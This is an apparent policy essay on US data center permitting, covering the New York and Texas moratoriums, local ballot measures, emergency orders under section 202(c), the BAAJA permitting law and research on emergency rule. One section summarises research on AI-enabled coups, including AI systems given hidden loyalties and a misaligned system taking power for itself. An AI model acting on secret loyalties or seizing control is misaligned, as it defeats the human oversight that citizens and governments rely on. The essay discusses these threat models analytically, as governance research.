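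On June 4 the legislature passed a stricter halt, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which would impose a one-year moratorium on state permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). The bill would also create separate electricity and water rates for large data centers and require public hearings before later permits. As of November 23, Hochul had not acted on the bill and had until the end of the year to sign or veto it, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

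In May, Governor Hochul told reporters that the state was not considering a full moratorium. Two months later she ordered a moratorium, and she then promoted it heavily in her campaign for reelection, according to WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026). Public opinion had moved against data centers in the meantime. Since she changed her position so quickly, she could change it again.

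### Texas's two pauses

Texas is a harder case for the race prediction because its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had welcomed the industry. On August 3, he ordered state regulators to audit every data center that wanted to connect to the grid (Cobler 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The same day, ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of the state, stopped its first group study of large power users. It also stopped approving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more to connect to live power, so the pause could affect data centers that were already built.

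On September 21 Abbott added a second pause, on environmental permits. Companies had to report their expected power and water use, cooling technology, noise, tax breaks and owners, according to Fox 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers*. None of the questions listed in the article concerned the AI models that would run in the data centers.

During the second pause, some permits for data center construction still went through, as two advocacy groups noticed in October. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that the environmental agency then suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and made companies apply on paper. On Friday, November 13, ten days after Abbott lost his reelection, his office told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centers affect communities.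 The agency was issuing permits again by Monday, although ERCOT's findings were not due until December 10. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that one early permit went to SpaceX, xAI's owner, for a $24 billion data center at its Starbase site.

No public notice had ended Texas's grid pause by November 28, so news reports that the state had lifted its freeze were only partly right, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. State commissioners will discuss ERCOT's reports on December 17. Meanwhile, a data center that generates all its own electricity may be able to proceed without ERCOT.

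The freeze affects less real construction than the size of ERCOT's queue would imply, because so many of the requests are speculative. In August the queue held more than 1,800 projects requesting over 474 gigawatts. By September ERCOT had excluded projects totaling 302 gigawatts from the first group study and conditionally placed only 66 gigawatts in its top tier.

Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated Abbott, takes office in January. If she keeps her promise to halt approvals, legal friction in Texas will soon increase again.

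### Polls and the November elections

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centers and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review for certain industrial projects. Over all of 2026, voters favored limits in 46 of 47 measures, according to a count by the election site Ballotpedia cited in Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026). Sanders used the same figure in his December speech. Citizens, rather than officials, proposed more than half of the November measures, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

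Most of these places are small. In *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, an article from the advocacy group More Perfect Union, Slade, Stockton and colleagues count 265,967 votes on local moratoriums, or roughly 6,000 per measure. Of those votes, 77% supported restrictions.

Many of the measures are also limited. The most common approach was a cap on power demand, typically 25 megawatts, and some measures last only 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have their approvals. One Kansas measure went much further, with a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day that only another public vote can reverse, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). County officials under pressure to help the country win a race could not repeal that ban on their own.

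The opposition extends well beyond these towns. An ABC News poll reported by American Journal News found that 72% opposed building data centers in their own community and 66% opposed building more anywhere in the United States. The small gap matters for the race prediction because it suggests that people don't simply want the buildings somewhere else. Most Americans apparently don't think the country needs more data centers, despite more than a year of official talk about winning the race.

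Democrats won control of both houses of Congress and opposed data centers in many campaigns. Slade and colleagues count at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who supported a federal moratorium, 17 of whom took seats from Republicans. They also count six such governors. Their group opposes the data center industry, and its counts do not show that the issue decided the races. Democrats had gained 44 House seats by November 19, so many of these candidates might have won anyway.

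So far, proposals in Congress mostly attach conditions to building data centers. Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, plans to combine several bills into one in the new Congress (Saxena, *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*, 2026). The combined bill would make data centers pay for the power and grid equipment they need, require them to disclose their water use, and ban secrecy agreements with public officials. By September, the House had already passed a milder bill, with support from both parties, that would make state regulators consider charging data centers for their electricity costs (News From The States, *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck*, 2026). Neither proposal would halt construction, and President Trump could veto a bill that did.

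Popular opposition does not always produce a state law either. Illinois legislators failed to pass a data center bill in the spring and again after the election. When asked which issues remained, the House sponsor answered "everything", according to CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026). Environmental groups, labor unions and the industry still disagreed about water, backup generators and payments to communities. They hoped to have new text by December 18.

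### What the record says about the prediction

Legal friction grew during the sixteen months after the administration published *Winning the Race*, so talk of a race was not enough to override ordinary law. That counts against the view that American politicians will drop permit requirements whenever competition with China comes up.

It is weaker evidence against Shulman. The federal government has behaved much as he would expect within its existing powers. It ordered faster permits, opened its own land and, in the xAI case, asked a court to dismiss a pollution suit partly on national security grounds. Friction grew because other officials control most permits. A county commissioner who approves a data center brings noise and traffic to her own voters, while any advantage over China is spread across the whole country. Abbott and Hochul, who are from opposite parties and both had elections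 in November, paused data centers within three weeks of each other. For Shulman's prediction to come true in the United States, fear of a rival would have to reach those officials or their voters, or Washington would have to take over the decision.

Delay has also done the United States little harm, because it has had far more AI chips than China. A year's pause in New York does little to change that. Rivalry so far has consisted mainly of export controls, subsidies, competition for customers and diplomacy. Shulman himself said in 2024 that AI had not yet meaningfully changed the balance of power, and he expected governments to become much more afraid once it did.

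The Second World War, when the Army took land for the atomic bomb project, is a guide to how the United States behaves when it fears losing. A zoning ordinance that blocked the project would probably not have lasted long. Legal friction may well survive years of commercial competition, but in a serious military contest the government would probably override it for the largest AI projects. Smaller data centers could remain subject to the ordinary rules, because a government in a hurry would have little reason to fight hundreds of counties over them.

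Organized opposition could make a federal override harder. Before 2025, few voters had an opinion about data centers, so an override would have upset few people. Now a president who forced a data center on an unwilling county would face residents who know how to petition and sue, and in some states a governor elected on a promise to stop construction. This opposition might delay an override or lead the federal government to offer the county money first, but it is less likely to prevent one if most voters come to believe the country is in danger.

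### Events that would test it

Among military crises, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan would be the clearest test of whether legal friction survives a race, because Taiwan is home to TSMC, the world's largest chip manufacturer. The prediction is that Washington would quickly set aside zoning and air permits for AI projects. But a blockade would also cut off many of the chips that fill data centers, so more buildings might not help for a year or more. Washington might first set aside the rules that slow American chip factories. A smaller crisis did not have this effect: Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, and New York and Texas still paused approvals at home a few months later. That attack did not make Americans fear that they were losing, so it is weak evidence about a crisis that did.

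The effect of a Chinese lead in AI on American permitting would depend on how China gained it. If Chinese developers had more chips and power than American ones, the argument for faster approvals would become much stronger. If they built better models with fewer chips, faster permits for American data centers would not obviously help. Politicians might blame permits anyway, because repealing a rule is easier than closing a research gap. A lead would also have to be obvious to people outside the industry to change many votes.

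Congress could pass a law that overrides local refusals of data centers, as it has long done for interstate gas pipelines. A company with a federal certificate can build a pipeline through an unwilling county and take the land it needs, with compensation. A similar certificate for data centers would end the county veto that much of the resistance relies on. From January such a law would need Democratic votes in the House and, in practice, 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will hold 56 seats. If it passed anyway, after an election in which many of those members promised to restrain data centers, that would be strong evidence for the race prediction. Its failure during a real crisis would be strong evidence against it.

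Making permitting easier in general would not necessarily remove legal friction. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a permitting overhaul that cleared a procedural vote in the Senate on November 9, would make data centers pay for the transmission upgrades they need. According to Saxena, the bill would not let a developer ignore a county's refusal.

Texas may provide an earlier and smaller test. If Hinojosa halts approvals in January, developers on Army land in the state would avoid county zoning but would probably still need a state air permit and, unless they generated all their own power, a grid connection from ERCOT. The administration would then have to accept the delay, bargain with her, or look for legal authority to overrule the state on a project it considers important to national security.

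## What is lost when emergency powers suspend the checks

A federal government that wanted to overrule a state on an AI project might turn to emergency powers, which legally allow it to set aside ordinary rules in a declared emergency. These powers are useful after a hurricane, for example, when officials may need a power plant running that night and few people would want them to wait 30 days for public comments. But an emergency order saves time by skipping steps, and people outside the government rely on some of those steps to find out about a project, question it or stop it.

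### What an emergency order can remove

An ordinary approval often gives the public five things that an emergency order may not:

- **Notice.** People learn that a decision is coming while they can still affect it.
- **A hearing.** Officials and the developer have to answer questions, and their answers go on record.
- **A review of alternatives.** Officials compare the project with other ways of meeting the same need.
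- **A court's power to halt work.** A judge can stop a project before it is too far along to undo.
- **Private enforcement.** Neighbors can sue over a violation that regulators ignore.

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act can remove most of these checks at once. Congress passed it in 1935 after wartime power shortages, according to the law firm Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE's Use Of Emergency Authority To Prevent Coal Plant Retirement* (2026). It lets the energy secretary order companies to generate, deliver or share electricity during a war, or whenever the secretary decides that an emergency exists.

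Section 202(c) allows such orders "with or without notice, hearing, or report", so the secretary doesn't have to study alternatives first. A company that has to break an environmental law to obey the order is not considered in violation of that law, and nobody can bring a citizen suit over it. Even if a court later strikes down the order, the company remains protected for what it did while the order was in force.

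Congress also set some limits. An order that conflicts with environmental law must expire within 90 days and can require electricity only during the hours when the emergency makes it necessary. The secretary can renew it any number of times, but must first consult the agency responsible for that law. The agency's recommended conditions are public, and the secretary must explain any refusal to adopt them.

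The Energy Department used its emergency authority in this way during hot weather in 2026, when some data centers had to run their backup generators as a last resort. That seems reasonable, because heat waves end and blackouts can kill people. But the same protection could cover less reasonable uses. If the department had lawfully ordered xAI to run its Southaven turbines, the NAACP could not have sued over any pollution the order made necessary.

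### A 90-day order that has lasted more than a year

The J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close on May 31, 2025. A week earlier, the Energy Department ordered its owner, Consumers Energy, and the regional grid operator to keep it available for 90 days. State regulators and the grid operator had already approved the closure after extensive reviews. The department argued that outages were possible and that data centers needed more electricity, according to Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no 'emergency'*.

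Michigan and others asked the department to reconsider, and went to court when it did not respond by the legal deadline. On September 11, 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the order. National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE* explains that the judges defined an emergency as a risk to the grid that requires an immediate response from the Energy Department itself. The department must therefore have reason to believe the state will not act in time. According to the department's own sources, there was enough electricity for the summer, and the state, the grid operator and FERC all had ways to deal with a shortage.

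The ruling came nearly 16 months after the order, which had expired more than a year earlier. By then the department had replaced it several times, and in November it issued a seventh order, which runs until February 12, 2027. The judges had struck down only the first order, and the department has asked the full court to rehear the case, though CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open* describes the seventh order as defiance. By the time that order expires, the renewals will have kept the plant open for over 20 months past its closing date, under a power that Congress limited to 90 days at a time.

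The department has also used the power much more often. National Law Review counts 21 orders between 1977 and 2024, all responding to short-term crises such as storms and extreme temperatures, and 61 in the last two years.

The government has a serious argument for acting early. A Justice Department lawyer told the court that the energy secretary does not have to wait for a blackout, S&P Global reports. The judges partly agreed, saying a failing nuclear plant that might cause an outage in three years could be an emergency now if only immediate repairs would prevent the outage and the state seemed unlikely to act. The disagreement is over whether the secretary alone decides when ordinary planning has failed. States led by West Virginia supported the department's request for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling limits the department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid" (Lotshaw 2026, *States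 Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*).

The court's definition may also matter less in wartime, because war is a separate reason for issuing orders under section 202(c). A secretary acting during a war might not need to show a shortage of electricity.

State governments and environmental groups, not Consumers Energy, led the challenge to the orders. The company has spent more than $300 million obeying them, according to *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026), and wants to recover such costs from customers in Michigan and ten other states. An AI company might be even less likely to object, since an emergency order could give it the quick approval it wanted. A rule against outside lawsuits would then stop the people with the most reason to complain from suing.

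### When a court reversed a seizure

Courts can act quickly against emergency measures. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against Truman 6 to 3, less than eight weeks after the seizure. No law gave him the power to take the mills, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power in 1947. Truman returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

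The case is encouraging because the justices ruled against a president during a war, in an industry the military needed. But several things made it easier than a challenge over AI might be. The companies opposed the seizure and could afford good lawyers. The seizure was a single continuing act, so the government could not replace it with a new order every 90 days. Most importantly, Truman acted without Congress. If Congress gave a president broad emergency powers over data centers, *Youngstown* would offer much less protection, and judges would mostly be interpreting the new law.

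The ruling also worked because Truman obeyed it. To defy the Supreme Court and keep the mills, he would have needed officials, managers and perhaps soldiers to cooperate.

### What happens when fewer people need to agree

Even dictators need other people's cooperation. Armies need soldiers, and governments need civil servants to carry out orders. If enough of these people refuse, an attempt to seize power fails. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that this need for cooperation has protected people from tyranny, and that AI could remove it. An AI system that was better than the best human experts at developing weapons, planning strategy and hacking could do much of the work of soldiers and civil servants, and it might not refuse orders.

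Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen:

1. **Loyalty to one leader.** A head of state or company chief could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that person.
2. **Secret loyalties.** Someone involved in building an AI system could make it loyal to them in a way that is hard to detect. If an army or government later relied on the system, that person could use it against them.
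3. **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to seize power before anyone else had comparable ones.

They think such a coup would most likely come from leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state or military officials, and could happen even in an established democracy.

A commenter on the online forum LessWrong described another danger in response to the *AI-enabled coups* report. People who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, because they would no longer have enough human helpers to control it. A misaligned system could then take power for itself.

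The argument depends on AI systems that do not exist yet. Planners and hackers are also easier to replace than soldiers, because replacing soldiers would require building robots and weapons. The need for human cooperation is an imperfect protection, since many coups have succeeded with people's help. AI could therefore make an existing danger worse without being its only cause.

If Davidson and colleagues are right, emergency powers become more dangerous as AI improves. An emergency order removes the legal need for other people's consent, but today it depends on people to carry it out. Someone at Consumers Energy has to run the Campbell plant, and an inspector or engineer who thinks an order is illegal can refuse, resign or talk to a reporter. A government that could replace those people with AI would escape this practical check as well as the legal one.

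### What a government gains by controlling the sites

Permits also matter less to a government that owns the land or controls the electricity. Some proposals for faster construction, such as IFP's special compute zones, would put large AI data centers on federal land and use the Defense Production Act to help supply them. Grabow (2026) writes in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that the law was meant to mobilize industry for war but has become a way for presidents of both parties to subsidize the industries they favor. President Trump made two formal decisions under the act in April 2026, one on grid infrastructure and one on large-scale energy infrastructure (Sofi, 2026, *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout*).

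A government that controlled a frontier developer's site would gain three advantages:

- **Bargaining power.** A company whose chips sit on leased federal land would find it hard to refuse a demand, such as removing a restriction on how the military may use its model.
- **Secrecy.** If officials kept the site's permit records secret for security reasons, Congress and the press would find it harder to track how much compute the government could use.
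- **Control over access.** Officials could reserve computing power or the best models for themselves, which is close to the third danger that Davidson and colleagues describe.

Government control could also make AI safer, because officials with access to a site could inspect it, protect it against foreign hackers and stop a dangerous training run. Leaving data centers entirely to private companies would not remove the risk of a coup, since Davidson and colleagues also count the leaders of frontier AI projects among the people most likely to attempt one.

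Local permits would do little to prevent a coup that relied on existing data centers, and a zoning board cannot tell whom an AI system obeys. A public record of large sites, judges who can stop illegal work, and more than one company with advanced models would be more useful because they would help people outside the executive branch notice a problem and respond. The main danger of emergency powers is that they could remove the public record and court oversight, which matter much more than a hearing about noise.

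### What research on states of emergency has found

Lührmann and Rooney's *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019) used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The version they published in 2021, *Autocratization by Decree*, reports 75%. Erosion here means a decline in a country's democratic qualities, which does not have to end in dictatorship.

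These percentages are relative increases. If a democracy normally had, for illustration, a 5% chance of eroding in a given year, a 59% increase would raise it to about 8% and a 75% increase to nearly 9%. With a baseline that low, most emergencies could end harmlessly even if the finding is correct.

The cause of the relationship is hard to know. A war or economic collapse might lead a government to declare an emergency and also weaken its democracy, which might have declined even without the declaration. A leader who already wants more power may also declare an emergency to help get it. Lührmann and Rooney compare a state of emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make the patient worse. Their results are consistent with both.

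*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, considers how terrorism can damage democracy through emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state and the rise of populist politics. It tentatively concludes that the last two do most of the damage. A study that counts only declared emergencies can miss governments that rule by decree without declaring one. The Israel Democracy Institute describes this pattern in India, where the president has issued many orders at the government's request.

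In *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. Basic rights also suffered more afterwards where governments could declare an emergency more easily. The result on deaths surprised them, and they think the most likely explanation is that some governments use disasters as an excuse to gain power. The finding weakens the assumption that more executive power at least produces a better response, although countries with different constitutions also differ in other ways.

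None of this research measures what happens when an energy secretary keeps a coal plant open. An order under section 202(c) does not restrict elections, newspapers or Congress, whereas a national state of emergency can restrict all three. In *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*, Lührmann and Rooney applied their findings to that declaration and wrote that it carried real risks, although American democracy was much more robust than Turkey's. The research supports caution about broad emergency powers, especially ones that a leader can renew alone, but provides little evidence about narrow ones that expire.

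### Does slow procedure encourage emergency rule?

People who want faster permits can argue that ordinary procedure causes some of the problem, because too many vetoes give a government a reason to look for a way around them. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in December that over a trillion dollars of approved projects were "just sitting there" because of permitting, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. If ordinary approval took six months instead of four years, fewer people would accept a claim that there was no time for it.

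The Campbell case does not fit this explanation very well, because Michigan's process had finished and the federal government disliked the result. Grist also reports that the administration had committed about $4 billion by mid-August to pay companies to stop offshore wind projects that could have powered more than 15 million homes. If slow permits were the only cause of the electricity shortage, the government would presumably have wanted those projects. Faster permits would remove one reason for using emergency powers, but an official who wanted a different outcome could still use them.

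### Speeding up approval by statute

Congress has now tried to shorten ordinary procedure through the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which President Trump signed on December 3, 2026. The act mainly changes federal reviews, so a data center benefits if it needs federal land, a permit to fill wetlands or a new gas pipeline.

The table compares BAAJA with an emergency order under section 202(c).

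| | Emergency order under section 202(c) | Faster approval under BAAJA |
|---|---|---|
| **Deadline** | None needed, since the secretary can act at once | Time limits at each stage of an environmental review |
| **Scope** | Temporary generation, connection and delivery of electricity | Federal reviews of energy and infrastructure projects |
| **Expiry** | 90 days if it conflicts with environmental law, but renewable without limit | No general expiry, and later administrations have less power to revoke permits |
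| **Access to courts** | States and affected groups can sue after asking for a rehearing, but citizen suits over pollution the order requires are barred | People who commented and allege direct harm have 150 days to sue over an environmental review |
| **If the challenger wins** | The court can strike down the order, but companies stay protected for obeying it | The agency must correct its review, but the approval generally stays in force |

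The statute is better in some respects. Officials still have to study a project's effects and people can still comment, but developers can better predict how long the process will take. Lawsuits go straight to a federal appeals court, which removes a stage of litigation. Members of Congress also had to vote on the law in public. The Senate passed it 63 to 32, with 14 Democrats in favor, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026).

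However, BAAJA also takes away much of judges' power to stop construction, a protection that an emergency order can remove. Beveridge & Diamond's *BAAJA Delivers Long-Awaited Federal Permit Reform* (2026) explains that if a judge finds that an agency broke NEPA, the law requiring environmental studies, the agency generally has up to 180 days to fix the problem while construction continues. Foley & Lardner's *Congress Passes BAAJA* (2026) notes limited exceptions for preliminary injunctions, which still let judges stop work in some cases.

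This could affect AI sites directly. NRDC's *BAAJA Will Make It Easier and Faster to Build Data Centers* says the administration is considering more than 35 data centers on public lands. NRDC, an environmental group that opposed the bill, reports that a judge had already stopped one in Nevada because the administration tried to skip the required review, and says the new law would prevent judges from doing that again. If a developer can finish a building while an agency corrects its study, the developer has little reason to fear what the study finds.

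The review also becomes narrower. Agencies can consider only alternatives that fit the project sponsor's goals, according to Foley & Lardner. For a 500-megawatt data center, this could make it harder for officials to ask whether a smaller one or a different site would do less harm.

Sambhav Sankar of Earthjustice argues in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* (2026) that without a court remedy the law is almost impossible to enforce against officials acting in bad faith. The legal scholar Steve Vladeck, who supports some of the bill's provisions on power lines, objected in *Congress Should Press Pause on BAAJA* that it reached the Senate floor without a hearing or a committee report. Its sponsors had negotiated it for years, but other members had little chance to examine or amend it. An act of Congress therefore gives the public more say than an emergency order,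 but not always much more.

Congress could have gotten most of the speed without removing the court's power to halt work. Deadlines, direct appeals and a 150-day limit on lawsuits all shorten the wait for a decision. Letting construction continue after an agency has lost in court instead weakens the incentive to do the review. Congress could keep the first three changes and let judges stop a project whenever an agency has skipped a required study entirely. That would delay few developers whose agencies had followed the law.

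A later Congress could restore that power, but it might be hard to apply to sites approved before then. BAAJA limits a new administration's ability to revoke permits that an earlier one granted, so a data center approved after a poor review in 2027 might keep its approval under the next president.
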